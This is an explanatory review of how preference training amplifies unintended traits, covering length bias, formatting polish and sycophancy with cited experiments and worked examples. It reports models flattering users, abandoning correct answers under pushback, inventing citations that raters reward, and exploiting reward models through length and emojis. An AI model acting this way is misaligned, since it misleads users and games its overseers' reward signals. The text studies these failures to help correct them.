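Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. In adversarial imitation, a related method, developers train a classifier to tell the demonstrators' answers from the policy's. They give the policy a high score for answers that the classifier labels as demonstrations.

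Whether these methods go beyond what the demonstrators do depends on when the reward is fitted. In the beach post example, 70% of human summaries mention the bicycle ride. If the base policy π0 mentions it in 50% of its summaries, and the summaries differ in nothing else, an ideal classifier gives each summary log-odds of log[p(y)/π0(y)] of being a demonstration, where p is the demonstrators' distribution. Using these log-odds as the reward gives 0.34 to a summary that mentions the ride and −0.51 to one that doesn't.

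Maximising this reward at β = 1 multiplies π0 by p/π0, which gives p, so the policy mentions the ride 70% of the time, as it would after SFT. At β = 0.1, the policy mentions the ride in 99.98% of its summaries, although three in ten demonstrators left it out. This happens without any rater comparing summaries. The reward favours mentioning the ride only because people mention it more often than the base policy does, but strong maximisation makes the policy mention it nearly always.

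Refitting the reward removes the excess. Once the policy mentions the ride almost every time, a summary without it is much more likely to be a demonstration. A retrained classifier gives such a summary 7.3 and gives a summary with the ride −0.36, so the next update pushes the policy back. The two scores are equal only when the policy mentions the ride 70% of the time. (The updates have to be small, or the policy swings from one extreme to the other.)

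A common form of inverse reinforcement learning, the maximum-entropy form, has the same correction built in. It looks for the reward r under which the policy π = π0·exp(r)/Z gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The gradient of the average log-probability is

E[∇r] under p − E[∇r] under π,

where ∇r is the derivative of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. Each step raises the scores of the demonstrators' answers and lowers the scores of the policy's current answers. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward, the process ends at π = p. A developer who then froze the finished reward and maximised it with a smaller β would go past the demonstrators again.

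Maximising a learned score can therefore take a policy beyond what the people it learned from would do only if the score stays fixed while the policy changes, or if the score doesn't refer to answers the policy should resemble.

### Maximising a reward learned from comparisons

In RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes. Developers can retrain it on new comparisons between the latest policy's answers, but this corrects only the reward model's errors in predicting raters' choices. If raters still pick the longer of two padded answers, the policy keeps lengthening its answers because it has no human-written answers to imitate.

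DPO fits the raters' choices, though it can resemble copying because it trains on a fixed set of answers with a classification loss. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under ideal conditions, including exact optimisation and a reward model and policy that can express the same set of scores. DPO therefore belongs with RLHF in the table.

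*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example of how DPO differs from copying the chosen answers. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data consist of one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. SFT on the chosen answer is optimal when the first answer has all the probability. The DPO loss can reach zero when the first answer has a probability of 0.2, the second has 0 and the third has 0.8. The policy then mostly gives an answer that no rater has seen. Many other splits also give zero loss, so where the rejected answer's probability goes also depends on the base policy and on how the network generalises.

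RLHF and DPO can also give different results when training is less than ideal. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO beat the human-written summaries 49.7% of the time. The researchers then used the same comparisons to train a reward model, ranked 25 new summaries of each post with it, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. This raised the win rate to 56.1% without new human labels.

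The researchers favour the explanation that a reward is easier to learn from limited data than a good policy is. The win rate shows that searching through the model's own answers can produce summaries that a judge prefers more often, using the same set of comparisons. It can't show whether the summaries became better or only more appealing to GPT-4o.

### Changing only the labels or only the objective

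In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how much of the problem comes from the labels and how much from the objective. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers had labelled about half of the preference data automatically, with a large Qwen3 model's answer as the chosen one and a small Qwen3 model's answer as the rejected one. Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking factual questions that the models answered correctly, then pushing back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" and counting how often a model switched to a wrong answer. The large Qwen3 model switched 22.5 times as often as the small one.

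OLMo 3 switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO on the full preference data. After DPO on the automatically labelled pairs alone, it switched 35% of the time. When the researchers kept the same answers and objective but reversed those labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

SFT on the chosen answers from the full preference data raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. In this experiment, the labels determined whether sycophancy rose or fell, and the training objective accounted for a large part of the size of the change.

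The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the labels from the effect of maximising, because SFT on the chosen answers never uses the rejected ones and so has less information as well as a different objective. Labels that record which model wrote an answer are also a poor substitute for human judgments.

Their simplicity does make it possible to say what each method aims for. Let pC be the distribution of the model that writes the chosen answers and pR that of the model that writes the rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the labels exactly, with the score r(y) = log[pC(y)/pR(y)]. SFT on the chosen answers has pC as its target. The target of DPO is proportional to

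π0(y)·[pC(y)/pR(y)]^(1/β).

Suppose a trait appears in 20% of the chosen answers, 2% of the rejected ones and 12% of the base policy's, with no other differences. Copying the chosen answers would raise the trait to 20%. The DPO target at β = 1 is 63%, far above the rate in either source, because DPO applies the contrast between the sources to the base policy's existing behaviour. Reversing the labels gives a target of 1%, below both. Blank and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of sources: the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models.

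The sycophancy arose without labels that favoured agreement. A language model judged that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stated view. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues infer that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset, which would make it hard to find by inspecting individual labels.

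Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 model and saw a much smaller rise, from 60.5% to 63.8%, on the benchmark most like this one. Their pushback was heavier, escalating to claims of authority and then to citations, and the model already gave way most of the time before DPO. That may have limited how much further DPO could raise the rate. For Tülu 3, another open model, both teams found that the original DPO stage slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on answers from the two Qwen3 models, the sycophancy more than doubled. DPO can evidently strengthen or weaken a trait, depending on the comparisons.

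*Objective Matters* (2026) also holds the data fixed, and compares how vulnerable six fine-tuning objectives leave a model to adversarial prompts. SFT and DPO left models most vulnerable, while ORPO, which combines a supervised loss with a contrastive one, left them least vulnerable. ORPO's protection may not extend to other faults, since it was among the six methods that spread sycophancy at least as much as DPO in the experiments of Blank and colleagues.

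### What the comparison format adds

Comparisons leave out information that demonstrations contain, even before any maximising. A comparison records which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. A pair of excellent summaries and a pair of terrible ones can get the same label. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so the labels can't identify a score at which an answer is good enough.

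Pairwise labels depend only on differences in reward, which does no harm by itself because the optimal policy also depends only on those differences. The problem is that the labels may not show where a preference stops. If raters prefer the longer of two answers between 100 and 300 words, for example, the labels don't show whether that preference ends at 300 words or continues indefinitely. Demonstrations do mark a stopping point, because the SFT loss rises when the policy overshoots. Comparisons can mark one too, but only if some of the candidates go past it. For example, a rater who picks a 300-word answer over both a 200-word and a 400-word answer has shown roughly where to stop.

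When raters always prefer the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens, so no finite gap fits best. The size of the gap then depends on the reward model's size, its other training examples and how long it is trained. As a result, the policy maximises a score whose scale was not determined by the raters' choices.

The model being trained usually writes the answers that raters compare, so raters see its fabrications. A person writing a demonstration about a medical condition is unlikely to invent a journal article and cite it, but a language model may. If the rater doesn't notice the false citation and picks the answer, her choice counts as evidence for everything in it, including the citation. When developers collect more comparisons from the updated policy, raters see such answers more often and have more chances to reward them. Using pairs written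 by other models, as in the OLMo 3 data, weakens this feedback loop, but the pairs still contain those models' fabrications.

Judging and writing also draw on different knowledge. A writer who knows the subject uses that knowledge to decide what to include. A rater who neither knows the subject nor looks things up has to judge the finished answer by what is visible, such as its structure, level of detail and how sure it sounds. Gudibande and colleagues think this is why their crowd workers rated the imitation models so highly. The workers had good records on the platform and earned roughly $15 an hour, but people without expertise or much time can easily miss factual errors. As the researchers added more imitation data, the ratings levelled off and accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell. Such ratings would have given a reward model little training signal to favour accuracy over style.

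*FLAME* describes a similar problem in the reward itself. The standard reward in its experiments often favoured longer, more detailed answers, which led the model to make more false claims.

The writer's advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because much of her knowledge doesn't reach the model. Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues show that a model learns unfamiliar facts slowly from demonstrations and can forget others in the process. It more easily learns to write the way a knowledgeable person does.

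### Faults that demonstrations never show

Comparisons also have an advantage over demonstrations, for much the same reason that they are risky. A rater who sees the model's mistakes can reject them. Demonstrations by writers who never invent citations include no invented citations marked as bad, so a model trained on them may still sometimes invent one.

During supervised fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token of text that a demonstrator wrote. In use, it continues its own text, so a small error early in an answer may put it in a position that no demonstration covers. Comparisons between the model's complete answers include such positions, so training on these comparisons can teach the model to avoid those positions or recover from them.

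Training on pairwise preferences can push a model away from its own current mistakes as well as towards better answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) includes a DPO baseline designed to use this advantage. The model answers a clean prompt and the same prompt wrapped in text that tends to draw out bad behaviour. Its answer to the clean prompt becomes the preferred response to the wrapped prompt, and its answer to the wrapped prompt becomes the rejected response.

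Blank and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels shows most clearly how well training on contrasting pairs can remove a behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 gave way to pushback 12% of the time, and DPO on the reversed pairs nearly eliminated this. Becker and colleagues found another improvement in the official OLMo 3 models. On the biography test, refusals rose from 9 after supervised fine-tuning to 200 after DPO, and the share of supported claims rose from 31% to 46%. But on a broader test of factual accuracy, that share fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%. The DPO stage also used different data, so the biography results don't isolate the effect of the objective.

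All these gains depend on correct labels. In the consistency experiment, the researchers knew which answer was better because they had constructed the pair. But a rater fooled by an invented citation labels the worse answer as better, and DPO then makes the honest answer less likely relative to the one with the invented citation.

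## Length and surface polish

Preference training often makes answers longer, and researchers have measured this side effect more thoroughly than most. In the comparisons, the longer answer wins only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet a policy trained on them can more than double the average length of its answers. A preference for bold type, lists and emojis can spread the same way, from the raters' labels to the reward model's scores and then to the policy's answers.

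### How a slight preference for length grows

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer in each pair treated as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 synthetic pairs of replies, in which the worse reply came from a language model prompted to be unhelpful. For each dataset, the researchers compared an SFT model with the same model after PPO.

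| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length after SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain that remains at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
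| Win rate over SFT when length is the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, while the trained reward model matched 61.5% of the labels in a test set. The length rule's improvement over random guessing is therefore about half the reward model's, and nearly half on the other two datasets.

The reward models' scores tracked length far more closely than the training labels did. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, the highest of the three datasets, although WebGPT's labels favoured length the least. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference in score within each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the longer answer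 usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs that the model got confidently wrong. Length is easier than quality to learn from noisy labels, so it can dominate the score even when it barely affects the raters' choices.

PPO then maximised these scores. To see how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the SFT and PPO answers within each band. If PPO had improved the answers without lengthening them, the whole gain would have appeared within the bands. On WebGPT, only 2% of it did. The share was higher on Stack, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

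The 2% figure is less reliable because the PPO answers on WebGPT were so much longer that few length bands contained many answers of both kinds. Tripling the KL coefficient kept the average answer at 120 tokens. The gain was then smaller, but 15% of it remained within the bands. The method also counts the effect of everything that longer answers contain, including useful facts, as an effect of length, so it can't show how much of the extra text was padding.

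### Using length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO without a learned reward model. The reward was

1 − |length/L − 1|,

which is highest at a target length L. They set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared the results with the SFT model's answers on 500 prompts per dataset. The length-only policies won about as often as those trained on the learned reward, and slightly more often on two of the datasets.

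The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain why the length-only policy won 56% of the time. Its answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers drew eight answers from the WebGPT SFT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Reweighting the SFT model's answers by length alone would not improve the answers of any given length, so PPO seems to have changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler and so led the policy to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

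These 2023 results come from small models and weak reward models, and they concern only helpfulness. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, and when the researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length and PPO did not lengthen the answers.

### Newer reward models can penalise length

People still tended to choose longer answers in later data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Better models may write longer answers, so these differences don't isolate a preference for length.

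Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness using school mathematics problems. For each problem they collected an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). They checked how often five reward models scored each correct answer above the incorrect one. An unbiased reward model should do so equally often for both versions.

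The oldest of the five, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at scoring the shorter correct answers above the incorrect answer, but it usually scored the wordy correct ones higher. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Whether training on comparisons favors longer answers therefore depends on how developers prepare the labels, as the covariance condition would predict.

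### Bold type, lists and emojis

Zhang and colleagues found that people voting in Chatbot Arena favoured answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 usually favoured these features more strongly, and it also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not. The gaps were smaller in a dataset where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the answer with the higher average won.

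Votes on ordinary answers reflect both formatting and content, so the researchers also built 200 pairs of answers for each formatting feature. For each pair, they took an answer that contained the feature and removed only that feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a judge or reward model favoured the formatted version, with ties counted as half. An unbiased judge or model would score about 50%.

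| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| Zephyr (DPO model) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 |

Nearly all of the preference models rewarded bold type, but their scores for emojis varied widely. The kind of polish a policy learns therefore depends on which preference model the developer uses.

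A few examples are enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold type or lists from a dataset and trained a reward model on the remaining pairs, about 72,000. It favoured the version with a list 51% of the time. That figure rose to 77.5% when they added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the only difference was that the chosen answer had a list. The same share of bold-type pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs are unusually clear evidence because nothing else distinguishes the two answers and no other pairs contradict them.

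The researchers then used such reward models to train policies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used a lot of bold type and lists, and DPO increased both, even with the reward model trained on the filtered data. The researchers also started from an SFT model with much lighter formatting and compared ordinary DPO with PPO and iterative DPO, which generates and labels new answers in each round. The methods that kept generating new answers increased the formatting more. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts led to about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds led to much more. Formatting is easier to change than content, so repeatedly scoring a policy's new answers with the reward model and training on the results can quickly raise its score this way.

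Polish can also hide errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Some answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 chose a worse answer because of its bold type.

### Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 dispute

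Chatbot Arena publicly ranks language models by its visitors' votes, which gives companies a reason to optimise for those visitors. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model with one strength for each language model. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced style control, which adds terms to this model for differences in length and formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. Suppose one language model beats another in 60% of votes and always writes the longer answer. If longer answers also win 60% of the votes between equally strong models, style control attributes the whole lead to length.

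LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens with the question of why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Controlling for length and formatting lowered GPT-4o-mini's rank and raised the Claude models' ranks.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and advertised that one of the new models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena. An unreleased experimental version optimised for conversation had earned that rank. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference, and published more than 2,000 of the votes so that people could read the answers. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

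The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, perhaps because its answers were better in substance or because voters liked a tone that the correction for length and formatting didn't capture. Companies could also test several private versions on the site and publish only the best result. This amounts to best-of-N selection among models, with visitors' votes as the reward.

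Later in 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emoji count and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. LMArena acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better. A statistical correction can't fully separate the effect of a positive tone from that of quality if the two usually occur together.

### Why correcting one bias may not be enough

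Experiments on formatting suggest that fixing a reward model's biases one at a time may make others worse. OffsetBias is a version of the FsfairX reward model retrained to remove several biases. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it had a weaker preference than FsfairX for bold type (77.5% versus 95.5%) but a stronger one for lists (84% versus 68.5%).

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how correcting for one trait can make another more common. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Length, confidence and quality are each measured in standard deviations, and the reward is their sum. In the base policy's answers, confident answers tend to be shorter because hedges take up words (correlation −0.4), longer answers tend to be better (correlation 0.3), and confidence and quality are unrelated. If all three traits are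 normally distributed, training at β = 1 changes each trait's average by its covariance with the reward.

| What the reward includes | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, confidence and quality | +0.9 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Confidence and quality | −0.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Removing length from the reward stops the answers from growing, but the policy becomes more confident and gains less in quality. The reward favored confidence from the start, but it also favored length, which limited confidence because longer answers contained more hedges. If confident answers had tended to be longer, the same correction would have made the policy less confident. The side effects therefore depend on how the traits are related in the base policy's answers.

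#### A length penalty in training

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

As the length penalty λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 but predicted correctness less well, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA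 accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused these changes.

The results show less clearly how it did so. Dropping a hedge saves tokens, so the penalty directly rewards more confident wording, whatever the reward model favours. The reward model was also an unusual choice for a length penalty, because Fein and colleagues list it among those that already undervalue wordy correct answers. Accuracy may have fallen so much mainly because the penalty removed words the model needed, and the small rise in confidence may be a side effect.

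In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave way to users, although a correlation between length and endorsement suggested that the penalty might make this more common. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people on Reddit whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

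#### Corrections to the reward model

Developers can also remove length from the reward model itself. The method of Fein and colleagues starts from the network's final internal activations, the list of numbers from which it calculates the score. They average these activations over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents length. Scaled to a length of one, this direction is p. The correction replaces each activation h with

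h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part that lies along p. The reward model then calculates its score as usual.

The researchers tested the correction by having each of the five reward models choose the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With the correction, four of the five models chose answers with a higher length-adjusted win rate. On mathematics problems, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers did not train a policy on the corrected scores in these tests, so the results don't show how the correction would affect reinforcement learning.

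The same method reduced the penalty for hedging, but it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without weakening agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. All five reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. A developer who removes length bias can therefore leave behind biases that are harder to find and remove.

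Another published method fits a smooth curve of score against length over all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the same five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037 with all answers pooled. But best-of-N chooses among answers to a single prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models gave shorter answers higher scores after the correction. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the original. On mathematics problems, one of the five chose correct answers 3.6 percentage points less often.

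A test on a fixed set of answers can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, with the same correction and the same test results, can lead to four different outcomes depending on the base policy, ranging from a clean improvement to a loss of quality. The proof assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the base policy. The practical advice is to optimise against the corrected reward model and then measure several traits in the new answers. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had been reported with enough of these measurements to rule out a new bias. The two 2026 studies share several researchers, so independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably.

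### When longer answers are better

Longer answers are sometimes better. A person who asks how to install a program may need every step, and a rater who then picks the complete instructions over a shorter version has judged correctly. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be legitimate to optimise. Results from newer reward models also suggest that length is correlated with quality. The Skywork model used in the GRPO experiment undervalued wordy answers when correctness was held fixed, but its scores on a broad benchmark still had a correlation of 0.27 with length.

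Removing the whole correlation between length and reward also removes the part that reflects quality. In the earlier example, answers average 200 words with an SD of 50. Suppose the raters' bias adds 0.4 points per SD of length on every prompt. On half of the prompts, longer answers are also more complete, which deserves another 0.5 points per SD. The average slope is 0.65, so a correction based on all the data subtracts 0.65 on every prompt, although only 0.4 is bias. At β = 0.1, the policy then writes answers that are 125 words too short on both kinds of prompt. Where longer answers are more complete, it averages 325 words, compared with 450 under a reward without the bias.

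Changing the comparisons has a similar drawback. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT this eliminated the positive correlation between score and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of that loss is unavoidable if the test labels share the raters' bias, because a reward model without the bias will disagree with those labels. Zhang and colleagues deleted all pairs containing bold type or lists, which removed 57% of their data and lowered accuracy in all four categories of a standard test. Training a separate output to absorb the effect of formatting worked better, bringing the preferences for bold type and lists close to 50% with little or no loss of accuracy.

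Training policies on balanced data had mixed results. On Stack, the average answer shrank to 148 tokens, well below the SFT model's 203, and the simulated annotators preferred the new policy's answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing shortened answers only from 94 to 82 tokens, and the new policy won just 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

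## Flattery and confident tone

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length. Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong, so measuring sycophancy requires knowing whether the user is right as well as reading the answer. Raters have the same problem, so they may choose an answer because it sounds supportive or confident.

### How a rater's leaning becomes a reward

In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that he thinks the answer is yes but isn't sure. One answer agrees with him, and another explains that muscle can shrink but can't become fat. The reward model gets direct evidence about agreement only from comparing one answer of each kind, not from comparing two that agree with him or two that correct him.

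Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' leaning on a prompt with a mixed-pair bias statistic. Draw an agreeing answer a and a correcting answer c from the base policy, take the log-odds that a rater picks a, and average over all such pairs:

B = E[log(P(a beats c) / P(c beats a))].

If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is log 1.5, or 0.41. If they have no preference, B is zero.

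Theorem 4 connects this statistic to the learned score. It applies when the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. The proof shows that the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers then equals B, so agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when B is positive. In that case, weak optimisation makes agreement more common, by the covariance rule in the earlier theorems.

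Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative B. Suppose that nine in ten of them beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are bad answers that win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. Very light optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 1, however, the bad answers hardly count, and the odds of agreement rise by about a third. The sign of B therefore predicts whether agreement becomes more or less common only when optimisation is weak.

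Theorem 5 covers raters who don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. The average score gap is still positive if B is large enough compared with the model's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs. For example, if all true and predicted probabilities are between 20% and 80% and differ by two percentage points on average, the gap is at least B − 0.125, so a steady 54% preference for agreement would make it positive. With larger errors the guarantee fails, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the score gap is −0.07.

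Raters might lean towards agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the belief and pick the answer that matches it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but didn't test it.

### What raters choose

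The best-known evidence of such a leaning comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

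Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. All else being equal, raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. But a six-point advantage adds 0.24 to an answer's score under the Bradley–Terry model. If 20% of the base policy's answers had such a feature and it was unrelated to anything else in the reward, maximising the reward at β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers with that feature to 74%.

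The same researchers tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and five crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed convincingly. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably came more from failing to spot a false argument than from wanting to please.

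The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar bias, scoring the agreeing answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This figure overstates the bias, because the correction gave no explanation, whereas the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another reward model. The agreeing answer usually scored below a correction with an explanation, but it still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

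More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreeable answers is weak overall and depends on who is rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with users' claims and whether those claims were valid. The answers came from human comparisons in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The last of these collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. Each difference in the table is the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable than their rivals minus the share that were less agreeable, in percentage points.

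| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

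Much of the preference for agreement appears when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is a striking exception. It fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, as the site's visitors do. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, their raters and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison is inconclusive.

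A weak preference in the labels can have a large effect after training. In the WebGPT labels, longer answers were preferred 55.7% of the time, and PPO based on those labels produced answers more than twice as long. The preference for agreement is stronger. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Agreement may be easier for a reward model to learn than validity, because agreement is usually visible in the text, while judging validity often takes outside knowledge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so how much sycophancy the datasets would produce is unknown.

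### Whether optimisation makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the supportive answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply.

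They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a separate SFT model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Some match with the prediction was likely, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the best-of-N answers. But the test also showed that the gap measured on scripted answers held for answers the SFT model wrote without those instructions. Across all the prompts, a PPO-trained version of that model was more sycophantic than the SFT version.

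The scripted answers leave some doubt about what the reward models were responding to. The instruction to agree told the generator never to admit that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers sound more confident. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone. Agreement also wasn't always a fault. For example, one of their sample prompts asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

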